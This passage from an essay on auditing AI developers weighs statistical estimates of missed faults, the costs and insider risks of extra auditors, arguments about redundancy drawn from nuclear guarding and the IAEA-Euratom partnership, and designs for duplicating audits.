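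Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults. They improved the estimates by grouping faults by how many inspectors had found them and using experience from earlier inspections. AI auditors have very little such experience. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, pointed out that most tests of the method had used documents with a known number of faults, and argued for testing it on naturally occurring faults before relying on it in real projects.

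The nearest equivalent in AI testing seems to be Good–Turing estimation, which needs only one tester. If many kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, many more probably haven't appeared yet. For example, if 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 test sessions, the next session has about a 1.2% chance (12 / 1,000) of revealing a new kind.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this as a baseline for its own method, in simulations that draw on 4,961 recorded sessions. The paper also gives a standard upper limit for the Good–Turing estimate, which adds

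(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / t)

where t is the number of sessions and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 1,000 sessions and δ = 5%, this adds 16 percentage points, so the 1.2% estimate has an upper limit of about 17%. With 100,000 sessions it would add only 1.6 points. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the approach to situations that a system has met too rarely for anyone to trust its performance in them.

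Good–Turing estimation works best when the tests are a fair sample of real use. An auditor who deliberately looks for the worst cases isn't sampling this way, which is one reason to compare two auditors' findings instead. But a perfect match between two searches can also mislead. Anthropic's wider search for break-ins found only the four serious ones it already knew about. Capture–recapture would estimate that none remained, but that estimate wouldn't cover break-ins the search couldn't detect.

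### What else does an extra auditor cost?

Another audit most obviously takes up auditors' time. When METR placed six researchers inside Anthropic, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In comments published by Global Security Mag, he predicted that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and that some things would go unreviewed. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If he is right, six more people should mostly read what the first six couldn't get to.

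The developer's staff also have to find documents, set up accounts and answer questions. The people who can answer questions about safeguards are often the ones who would otherwise be improving those safeguards. Two auditors who want the same evidence in different forms can double this work. The extra work is sometimes useful. For example, preparing transcripts for METR revealed the gap in Anthropic's first search.

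An extra audit also gives more people access to the developer's secrets. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance a year of leaking something important, carelessly or on purpose. If six people from outside have access, the chance of at least one leak is 3% a year. If 24 do, it is 11%. Good security can reduce these risks, but the auditors' own laptops and offices may be less secure than the developer's.

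People whose job is to protect a company can also be a threat to it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Guards may have had better opportunities to steal than other employees, so this doesn't show that they are less honest. An auditor with access to model weights would have a similar opportunity, so it makes sense to give auditors only the access that their particular claims require.

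### Landau's case for redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for accepting such costs in 1969. Reformers of public administration wanted to eliminate duplication and overlap between agencies as wasteful. Landau replied that an organisation without duplication can fail as soon as one part fails. Engineers had learned to build reliable machines from unreliable components by including spares, and he thought governments could do the same. Eric Lofgren, who writes a blog on weapons acquisition, has applied the argument to defence. He says unreliable units can form a system "with any arbitrarily high reliability" if there is enough redundancy.

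Farnam Street quotes another political scientist, Jonathan Bendor, who explained the mathematics using car brakes. If a car has one braking circuit that fails one time in 10, a second independent circuit cuts the chance of total failure to one in 100, and a third cuts it to one in 1,000. The benefit is smaller if the failures are correlated, and the same is true of auditors.

Landau's argument is strongest when a backup costs little compared with the disaster it prevents, and when nobody can tell in advance which part will fail. Both conditions are often true of safety audits. But unlike a spare braking circuit, an auditor may work less hard knowing that another auditor is checking the same thing, and could sell the developer's secrets to a competitor.

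### Sagan's objections

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains and simulates the three reasons he gave.

An extra component can cause a failure that destroys the whole system. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for terrorists, and an extra auditor might leak a model's weights.

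The second reason is that people may do less when others share their responsibility, as when auditors free-ride on each other. The third is overcompensation, where people take greater risks because they feel safer. In the running example, the chance of a fault is 3.6% after one clean report and 1.2% after two from independent auditors. If the developer responded to the second report by giving a model three times as many opportunities to do harm, the expected harm would be about the same as after one report.

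Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported the first two objections. Security improved at first as managers hired guards, then got worse as more of the guards turned out to be infiltrators. Managers reacted by hiring even more guards. Overcompensation left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators, but didn't cause the reversal by itself. The simulation assumes the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed while their numbers grow. If managers also expanded supervision, hiring more guards might not backfire.

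Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other's performance but questioned the size of the effect. Sagan had assumed, for illustration, that a guard working alone is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed how much Sagan's conclusion depends on the size of that drop.

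| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

*Our arithmetic from Bunn's assumptions: the chance that at least one guard is effective.*

The second guard helps even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption, and the third and fourth also help under Bunn's milder ones. Bunn also noted that a larger force can make each guard more effective, because guards who expect to lose may run away instead of fighting. A site with enough guards can also require two people for any critical task, so that a single traitor can't cause a disaster. The equivalent for auditors would be a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files alone.

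But Bunn warned that hiring in a hurry can lead to weaker background checks and shorter training. If a law suddenly required twice as many AI auditors, many of the new ones would probably be inexperienced.

There was no public data on how much guards' effectiveness falls as their numbers grow, so Bunn proposed collecting it from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. Researchers could collect similar data from auditing games by giving teams of different sizes a model with the same planted faults and telling some auditors that others are working on the same model.

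### How two nuclear inspectorates stopped duplicating each other

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, both check that nuclear material in Europe isn't diverted to weapons. Until 1992, IAEA inspectors either watched Euratom's inspectors at work or joined them in a team, depending on the type of plant.

*Safeguards in the European Union* (Thorstensen and Chitumbo, 1995) describes the duplication this caused. In 1990, the IAEA took more than 300 samples of nuclear material for analysis and Euratom probably took at least as many, although about half the total would have been enough. The two bodies analysed their samples in separate laboratories and were also developing different video surveillance systems.

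In April 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom agreed on the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each body could rely on the other's work. At ordinary power reactors, for example, one inspector from either body could carry out a quarterly inspection. The two bodies began to share laboratories, instruments and training, and to replace some inspectors with cameras.

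The IAEA's inspection work in the countries concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Part of this drop came from the closure of two large plants rather than from the new approach. But the IAEA also cut its work at individual plants, in one case from 450 days a year to 65. It used some of the saved time for inspections in the former Soviet Union, which were closer to a first look at claim B. Plant operators also spent less time on inspections and faced fewer conflicting demands.

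The IAEA and Euratom each kept the right to reach their own conclusions. The IAEA also insisted on access to all the information it needed and on meeting its own inspection criteria. Hans Blix, its director general, told the agency's board that an arrangement "tantamount to a delegation" of its tasks would be unacceptable. The cameras had seals to reveal tampering and devices to confirm where they were installed, so the IAEA didn't have to rely on Euratom's assurances. Staff from both bodies reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

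By sharing instruments and laboratories, the two inspectorates gave up separate evidence, so a badly calibrated instrument or a laboratory mistake could lead both to the same wrong conclusion. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, say that verification remained effective, but they report only the savings, not how many diversions or errors the inspectors would have caught before and after the change. The change therefore shows that two auditors can share much of their work at far lower cost, but not that they lose nothing by doing so.

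AI auditors could copy parts of this arrangement. For example, they could share one set of tamper-proof logs and each draw their own conclusions, so the developer would not have to prepare the same evidence twice. This would be less suitable if the main doubt is whether the logs are complete, or if no treaty guarantees the auditors access.

### Comparing the designs

Suppose a developer makes ten claims, each equally likely to contain a fault. A regulator can have all ten audited twice, or have all ten audited once and then a random two audited again.

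| Design | Audits needed | Faults found if errors are independent | Faults found if error correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit of each claim | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| Random duplication of two claims | 12 | 74% | 72% |
| Full duplication | 20 | 91% | 80.5% |

*Illustration: auditors from the running example, ignoring false alarms.*

Full duplication gives auditors a second chance to find every fault. It also protects readers if one auditor is incompetent or dishonest, and provides the most data for capture–recapture. But it uses twice as many auditors, takes up more of the developer's time, and exposes every secret to a second group of people. If it requires ten more auditors, they could instead examine ten claims that nobody has checked.

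If errors are independent, each extra audit in the table adds 2.1 percentage points under either design, so random duplication finds no more faults per extra audit. Its advantage is that rechecking only part of the first auditor's work deters dishonesty throughout it, as the back-checks in Gujarat seem to have done. Rechecks can also reveal which auditors need closer checking. But a single missed fault is equally weak evidence of carelessness and of corruption, and with only two rechecks per developer, it would take many developers to judge an auditor reliably.

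With random duplication, most faults the first auditor misses will stay hidden. In the example, eight of the ten claims are audited only once. Random duplication is therefore a poor choice for a claim where a single missed fault could be catastrophic.

With either design, the regulator can ask auditors to submit separate first reports, so that neither can copy the other, and compare them afterwards. The comparison can uncover mistakes in method, as it did when three AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1. The auditors can also work out which of their findings match, which makes capture–recapture possible.

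Writing separate reports and then a joint one takes longer, and neither auditor can publish a full conclusion until the slower one has finished. An auditor that finds something dangerous should be able to warn the developer and the regulator immediately, even though this makes the other auditor's report less independent. The auditors also need permission to show each other confidential findings, which METR's isolated team at Anthropic may not have. And they may be tempted to settle their differences with a vague compromise, so readers should be able to see the first reports as well as the joint one.

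A regulator can use different designs for different claims. Suppose a fault in two of the ten claims would do ten times as much harm as a fault in any other. Auditing those two claims again would prevent about 3.6 times as much harm as auditing two randomly chosen claims again. But if the first auditor knew that nobody would recheck the other eight, it would have less reason to be careful with them. The regulator could therefore always recheck the two most important claims and recheck one of the other eight at random, which would take 13 audits instead of the 20 needed to audit every claim twice.
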